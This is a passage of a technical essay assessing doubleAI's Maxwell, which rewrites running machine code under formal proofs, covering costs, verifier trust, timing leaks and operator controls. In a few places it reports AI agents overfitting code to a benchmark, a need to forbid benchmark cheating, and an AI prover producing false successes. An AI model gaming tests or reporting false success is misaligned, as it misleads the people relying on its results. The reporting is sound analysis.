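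When Anthropic moved its Messages API to Rust, checking the new version took much longer than writing it. *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Getting it ready for customers took months, according to TechRepublic. Users of a live system often rely on quirks that no test covers, so Anthropic treated the old API's behavior as correct, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed differences between the two versions. Maxwell could avoid much of this delay if its proofs work as doubleAI describes.

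The rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, shows what the writing stage can cost. Agents moved it to Rust in eleven days, a job that its developer, Jarred Sumner, said would take a team about a year, Techzine reports. Willison (2026) relays an estimate of $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, most of it for reading. The agents read 5.9 billion new tokens and 72 billion cached ones, and wrote 690 million. Claude Code, which uses Bun, then started 10% faster on Linux. The speedup alone would be a poor return, but the rewrite was also a response to Bun's growing number of bugs.

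Smaller tests suggest that an agent's results depend heavily on its instructions. Woolf (2026), in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, had agents write and optimise Rust versions of data-analysis algorithms. When Woolf asked for the fastest possible code, Claude Opus 4.5 adjusted a few settings and stopped. It did much better when told to measure a fixed baseline first, make every benchmark at least 1.2 times as fast, and never cheat on the benchmarks. With successive models, the total gains reached 2× to 20×, depending on the field.

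In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu found smaller gains on realistic work. An agent spent a month speeding up a program that searches text for patterns, but fitted it closely to one benchmark. It produced more general improvements only after a warning about a second, hidden benchmark. Luu then had an agent build the faster code into ripgrep, a popular search tool. This version starts each search as usual while another thread compiles machine code for that pattern, then switches to the compiled code when it is ready. A few simple, long searches ran two to four times as fast, but a representative set sped up by about 7%.

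This is a small version of what doubleAI describes, and it took Luu a few minutes of typing. Luu adds that the obvious way to speed up repeated searches is to index the files. An agent that edits source code can propose adding an index, which may save more than any improvement to the search code, but a system that must preserve a program's behaviour exactly has less freedom to write index files to the user's disk.

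### When each route makes sense

Rewriting the source code suits a company that owns a large, slow program and has a reliable way to test a new version. The company can read the new code and pays for it only once. Suppose Maxwell and a rewrite would each cut a $10 million annual bill by 40%. At 25% of the savings, Maxwell would cost $1 million a year. A rewrite at Bun's price, plus $600,000 for engineers to check it, would cost less than one year's fee. For a program with a $100,000 annual bill, the fee would be $10,000 a year, and the rewrite would never be worth it.

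Maxwell would therefore be most useful to companies with many medium-sized programs, or with programs that they can't or don't want to edit. It would also suit code that needs retuning whenever the hardware or data change, if Maxwell can do this by itself. The biggest potential customers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, need it least because their own models already do similar work. Anthropic, quoted by Willison, says its model Mythos got Claude running on AMD chips in three days and ported or wrote almost all the kernels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has also improved kernels, which together with other work cut the cost of serving OpenAI's models by 20%, according to a July post by Willison (2026).

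A company can use both routes, but the savings won't simply multiply, because much of what Maxwell could remove from a Python program is Python's own overhead, which a move to Rust has already removed. If the savings did multiply, cutting a bill by 70% and then the remainder by 67% would leave 10% of it.

### Cheaper computing and total spending

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power had become worth using for more purposes. Computing could follow the same pattern. If the cost of a computation falls by a factor of *s* and use rises by a factor of *s*ᵉ, where the elasticity *e* measures how strongly use responds to price, total spending changes by a factor of *s*ᵉ⁻¹. If the cost falls to a third, an elasticity of 0.5 means that use rises 1.7-fold and spending falls by 42%. With an elasticity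 of 1.5, use rises 5.2-fold and spending rises by 73%.

A payroll calculation has an elasticity near zero, because a company won't pay its staff more often when the calculation gets cheaper. AI's elasticity is probably high. Martindale (2026) reports in *The price of AI is crashing* that AI prices have fallen faster than implied by Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. Yet Ferreira (2026) writes in *The enduring paradox of the AI economy* that costs can still spiral as models become more efficient.

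Traffic to Anthropic's API rose about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026. If the old version's CPU time per request was constant, the API now needs about 540 times as much CPU time as it did in early 2024, even after the 70% cut in CPU time per request. Most of the growth came before the cut, so the cut can't explain it.

For now, a shortage of chips makes a fall in total spending unlikely. The 60% rise in H100 rental prices suggests that if one customer gives up a GPU, another will soon rent it. Faster code then gets more computing out of the same chips without leaving any unused, which may also explain why Nvidia invested in doubleAI.

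Higher use complicates doubleAI's fee as well. Suppose a video company spends $100,000 a month on computing, Maxwell cuts the cost of each clip to a third, and the company responds by making three times as many clips. Its computing bill is still $100,000. The same clips would have cost $300,000 before, so a contract based on current use would count a saving of $200,000, even though the company would never have spent that money. At a 25% share, doubleAI would charge $50,000, and the company would pay 50% more in total than before. That could still be a good deal if the extra clips sell.

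## Unreviewed machine code in production

Constantin reports that no person reviews the changes Maxwell makes to a running program. doubleAI says a formal proof of each change replaces the review. Kleppmann (2025) had made the general case for this ten months earlier in *Prediction*, preferring that an AI prove its code correct rather than have people review it.

The case is stronger for machine code, which people review badly. glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, compares two strings on some recent processors with a routine of 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps, by Leip's count. Few engineers could tell from reading a rewritten version whether it was correct. Automatic checks before execution also have precedents, such as Java and .NET, which according to ACM Queue verify a program's bytecode (an intermediate form of the code) before they run it. But that check covers memory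 safety, types and access rights, a much weaker guarantee than equivalence to another program.

Unlike a proof, a review also lets someone ask whether a change is worth making on the busiest day of the year, and it means that somebody at the company knows the change happened.

### What has to be right

Every proof relies on some parts of the system being correct. Engineers call these parts the trusted base, and a mistake in any of them can let wrong code through.

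| Trusted part | Example of a mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of equivalence | It ignores the order of writes to disk | A power cut at the wrong moment loses data |
| Model of the processor | It gives zero for shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places, which on an x86 chip leaves the number unchanged | The verifier approves code that computes something else |
| Proof checker | It accepts an invalid step | Any wrong code may pass |
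| Guard | It checks an array's length just before another thread changes it | The fast code runs on data it can't handle |
| Swapping mechanism | It overwrites instructions that a thread is partway through | The program crashes, although both versions are correct |

Google DeepMind's proof about Signal gives an idea of how much has to be right before a proof can be trusted. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports that about 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of ARM instructions, or about 250 lines of proof for each of those lines. Maxwell can use the old code as its specification, but it would need models of several kinds of processor.

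Proofs about machine code also rely on conditions outside the program. Leip's proof assumes one specific CPU, memory requests that always succeed, and no outside interference with the process. Maxwell is designed to write into the process, which breaks the last condition. A complete proof would therefore have to cover the swap as well as the new code. For most servers, it would also have to account for multiple threads, which Leip's model leaves out.

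People could review the definition of equivalence once, even if they never look at individual changes. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved to meet its specification. It identifies the remaining risk as a correct proof of a wrong specification, and relies on human review of the specification to catch this.

Searching for speed makes flaws in a verifier more dangerous. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is wrong in a way that the verifier misses, and that these candidates are very fast because they skip work. A search through 10,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and will then probably choose it. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI system for writing proofs produced false successes in its early runs. The researchers added checks that reject any change to the claim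 or the trusted base, but acknowledge that an unforeseen trick could still get past these checks.

The damage from a weak verifier can be hard to notice. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, re-examined 2,638 machine-generated kernels that another system's tests had accepted and found that 39.5% were broken regardless of the tolerance used. Those kernels had passed tests rather than proofs, so the figure doesn't estimate Maxwell's error rate. But some of the faults Shrestha looked for, such as returning an ordinary number when the right answer is infinity, cause no crash or warning. A flaw in Maxwell's verifier could also affect many customers at once, especially if Maxwell reuses stored code for popular libraries.

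Customers would have fewer things to trust if they checked the proofs on their own machines. George Necula and Peter Lee proposed this in 1996 under the name proof-carrying code. The supplier does the hard work of finding a proof, and the customer's computer runs a small checker before accepting the program. This would protect customers even if somebody tampered with the code on its way from doubleAI. doubleAI has not disclosed where Maxwell checks its proofs.

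### The same answer at a different speed

Servers often check a 16-byte authentication tag, a code that shows a message is genuine. A carefully written routine compares all 16 bytes before returning a result, while a faster one stops at the first byte that differs. Both return the same result for every input, so a verifier that compares outputs will accept the faster one.

But the faster routine takes slightly longer when the first byte is right. An attacker who wants to forge a message can try all 256 values of that byte, keep the slowest, and move on to the next byte. Finding the whole 16-byte tag takes at most 16 × 256, or 4,096, guesses instead of up to 2¹²⁸. Timings are noisy, so the attacker has to repeat each guess. Even with 100,000 repeats per guess, the attacker would find the tag in under three days if the server answers 2,000 requests a second.

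Cryptographers prevent this with constant-time code. Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2026), in *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style*, define it by imagining an attacker who sees every branch the program takes and every memory address it uses. The code is constant-time if what the attacker sees doesn't depend on the secrets.

For example, a program may have to return *x* if a secret bit is 1 and *y* if it is 0. An ordinary `if` statement would branch on the secret. The constant-time version turns the bit into a mask of 32 ones or 32 zeros and computes

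(*x* AND mask) OR (*y* AND NOT mask)

which takes the same steps either way.

Ordinary compilers sometimes undo this work. *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support*, a proposal to the developers of the LLVM compiler tools, shows C code that uses arithmetic to avoid a branch on each bit of its input. The Clang compiler turned the arithmetic into a test of the bit and a jump that skips one instruction when the bit is 0. The example comes from Antoon Purnal, who showed in 2024 that a leak of this kind in a new encryption standard was enough to recover a secret key within minutes.

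Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for leaks introduced by compilers in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. They compiled the libraries for six types of processor with many versions of two compilers, ran each routine with different secret keys, and compared the branches taken and memory addresses used. Across 44,604 tests they found several such leaks, even in code whose source had been formally proved free of them. The compilers had optimised the arithmetic by replacing it with code rated as better by their rules. Code for the common PC and ARM processors had fewer leaks, and not every leak is exploitable.

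These patterns would be harder for Maxwell to preserve than for a compiler. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a way for programmers to mark a choice in the source code so that the compiler doesn't change it. The finished binary contains only ordinary instructions, so a system that starts from the binary can't see the mark. Profiling might even lead Maxwell to add a branch that leaks a secret bit, since a branch runs fast when the bit nearly always has the same value.

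Specialisation can also expose secrets. If a profile shows the same value in every call, an optimiser may build that value into the new code. If the value is an encryption key, the key ends up in the machine code, and perhaps in a log or a store of code for later runs.

Some security protections have no effect in normal execution. Processors predict which way a branch will go and start executing that path before the branch condition has been computed. Spectre attacks exploit the traces that wrong predictions leave in the cache. One defence replaces a sensitive value with zero whenever the prediction is wrong. This replacement never happens in a correctly predicted run, so an equivalence proof based on normal execution would let an optimiser delete the defence as useless work.

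A verifier could rule out new timing leaks without knowing which data are secret. For every two inputs *a* and *b*, it would have to prove

if record_old(*a*) = record_old(*b*), then record_new(*a*) = record_new(*b*)

where "record" is the list of branches and addresses. An attacker who couldn't tell two inputs apart before then still can't. To cover Spectre, the record would have to include the processor's wrong guesses. The rule is strict, however. It would forbid most guards that test a value, because such a guard is itself a new branch that depends on the data.

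Leading proofs of cryptographic software still don't cover leaks through timing. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes proofs that code in Microsoft's SymCrypt library computes the right results, but the library's developers look for leaks separately by testing the compiled binaries. The Signal proof doesn't cover leaks through timing or power use either, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. doubleAI's product site doesn't mention timing, though the company would have good reason to advertise proofs that covered it. It is safest to assume that Maxwell's proofs don't, and that Maxwell shouldn't be used on cryptographic code.

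### Memory, delays and failures

Faster code often uses more memory, for example to keep a second copy of a table in a more convenient order. Suppose a service uses 3 gigabytes and its operator has set a 4-gigabyte limit. If the new code adds a 1.5-gigabyte copy, Linux will kill the process. A proof that assumes memory is always available, like Leip's, would not cover this failure.

Optimising for average speed can also make the worst case much slower. A simple form of quicksort is usually faster than heapsort, and both return the same sorted list. With a million items, heapsort needs at most tens of millions of comparisons, but simple quicksort can need 500 billion if the items arrive in an unlucky order, which an attacker can choose.

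Other code matters only when something goes wrong. Many programs overwrite a password with zeros after using it, so that it won't appear in the file the system saves after a crash. Compilers have often removed such code because no output depends on the zeros. Databases write a record of each change to disk before making it, so that they can recover from a power cut. Reversing the two writes doesn't change the final data when a run finishes, but it may make recovery impossible if the power fails partway through.

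### Permission to change running code

A tool that rewrites a running program must be able to read and write that program's memory, either from inside the process or through the interface that debuggers use. It can therefore also access any passwords, keys and customer records stored there. Many Linux systems let a debugger attach only to programs it started, so an operator may have to relax this rule. An attacker who took over Maxwell, or the channel through which it receives new code, could run any code inside every program Maxwell optimises. Security software that watches for injected code would have to ignore Maxwell's code, and might then miss the attacker's too.

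Many systems forbid memory that is both writable and executable, so that an attacker who writes data into a program can't run it as code. JavaScript engines comply by writing new code first, then making the memory executable and read-only. Maxwell could do the same for a new function, but redirecting calls by overwriting the start of the old function means making the original code writable for a moment. Stricter systems block that change, or block execution of any page that a program has modified. iPhones generally run only signed machine code, with narrow exceptions such as browser engines.

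A signature shows that a file is the one its developer released, because changing a single byte invalidates it. Maxwell rewrites the running program without changing the file, so the signature stays valid but no longer describes the code that runs. The same gap affects attestation, in which a device proves to another party, such as a bank, that it started with approved software. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) assumes a device with such checks and an attacker who can still try to inject code into a running application. A check at start-up cannot distinguish a legitimate rewrite from an injected one. doubleAI could sign each replacement and have the customer's system check the signature before running it, but it has not described such a scheme.

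GPUs pose less of a problem here, because programs routinely load new kernels through Nvidia's driver while they run.

### Finding out what ran

When a program crashes, the operating system records the address of the instruction it had reached, and a table made by the compiler translates that address into a line of source code. An address in Maxwell's new code has no entry in that table. Java and JavaScript engines solve the same problem by producing their own tables, and Maxwell would have to do so too.

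A fault is harder to reproduce after the code has changed again. Two servers with the same release may run different machine code because they handled different traffic, and the version that failed may no longer exist a day later.

Even a correct rewrite can expose an old bug. Suppose one thread writes a new price within 1 millisecond, and another reads it after 3 milliseconds of other work. The programmer should have made the second thread wait for the first, but nobody noticed because the write always finished first. If Maxwell makes the second thread's other work four times as fast, that thread reads the price after 0.75 milliseconds and can get the old one. Turning Maxwell off makes the fault disappear, so engineers will blame the new code and may never look for the original bug.

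Auditors have a more formal objection, because the payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires documented approval, testing and a rollback procedure for changes to production systems. A company could approve Maxwell once and treat its later rewrites like a compiler's output. Whether an auditor would accept that probably depends on the records kept.

### Controls an operator could require

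The most useful record would be a log with the old and new machine code, the time, the server, the guard's conditions and a proof that others can recheck. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only its own model and specification, so the log should also contain the exact statement proved.

An operator also needs a switch that returns every function to the original code, because guards react only to conditions that Maxwell has identified. Restarting the program without Maxwell should restore the original code, since the file on disk never changed. But a restart can't repair data that incorrect code has already corrupted. The operator should also be able to exclude functions, starting with cryptography, password handling and anything with a strict time limit.

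Comparison runs, which execute a sample of requests on both the old and new code, can catch errors that the proof missed. If the new code gets one request in a million wrong, about 3 million comparisons give a 95% chance of seeing an error. A service that handles 1,000 requests a second and compares 1% of them would need three and a half days to run that many. The method doesn't suit requests with outside effects, such as payments, unless the second run is simulated.

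Staged rollout, in which a change reaches a few servers before the rest, limits the damage a bad change can do. It is less useful with a system that tailors code to each machine, because a week without trouble on one server is weak evidence that different code on another is safe. An operator could let Maxwell optimise one server and then copy the result to the others, but the code would be less tailored to those machines.

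doubleAI publicly describes two of these protections, the proof and the guard. Neither the home page of its product site nor its November post on DeepSeek mentions a change log, a switch for the operator, excluded functions, staged rollout or comparison runs for customers. Before signing up, a customer should check the terms of use and privacy policy linked from the product site, or a separate contract, to find out who pays if a rewrite corrupts data.

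There appears to be no public record of an incident involving Maxwell or of an independent audit. This is weak evidence of safety, since Maxwell has been in early access for less than seven weeks and customers might not notice or report a wrong result. An audit could begin by giving the verifier rewrites known to be bad. Google DeepMind did something similar with Signal when it put two old bugs back into an isolated copy of the code, and its system proved both versions insecure. For Maxwell, the bad rewrites should include a tag comparison that stops at the first wrong byte.
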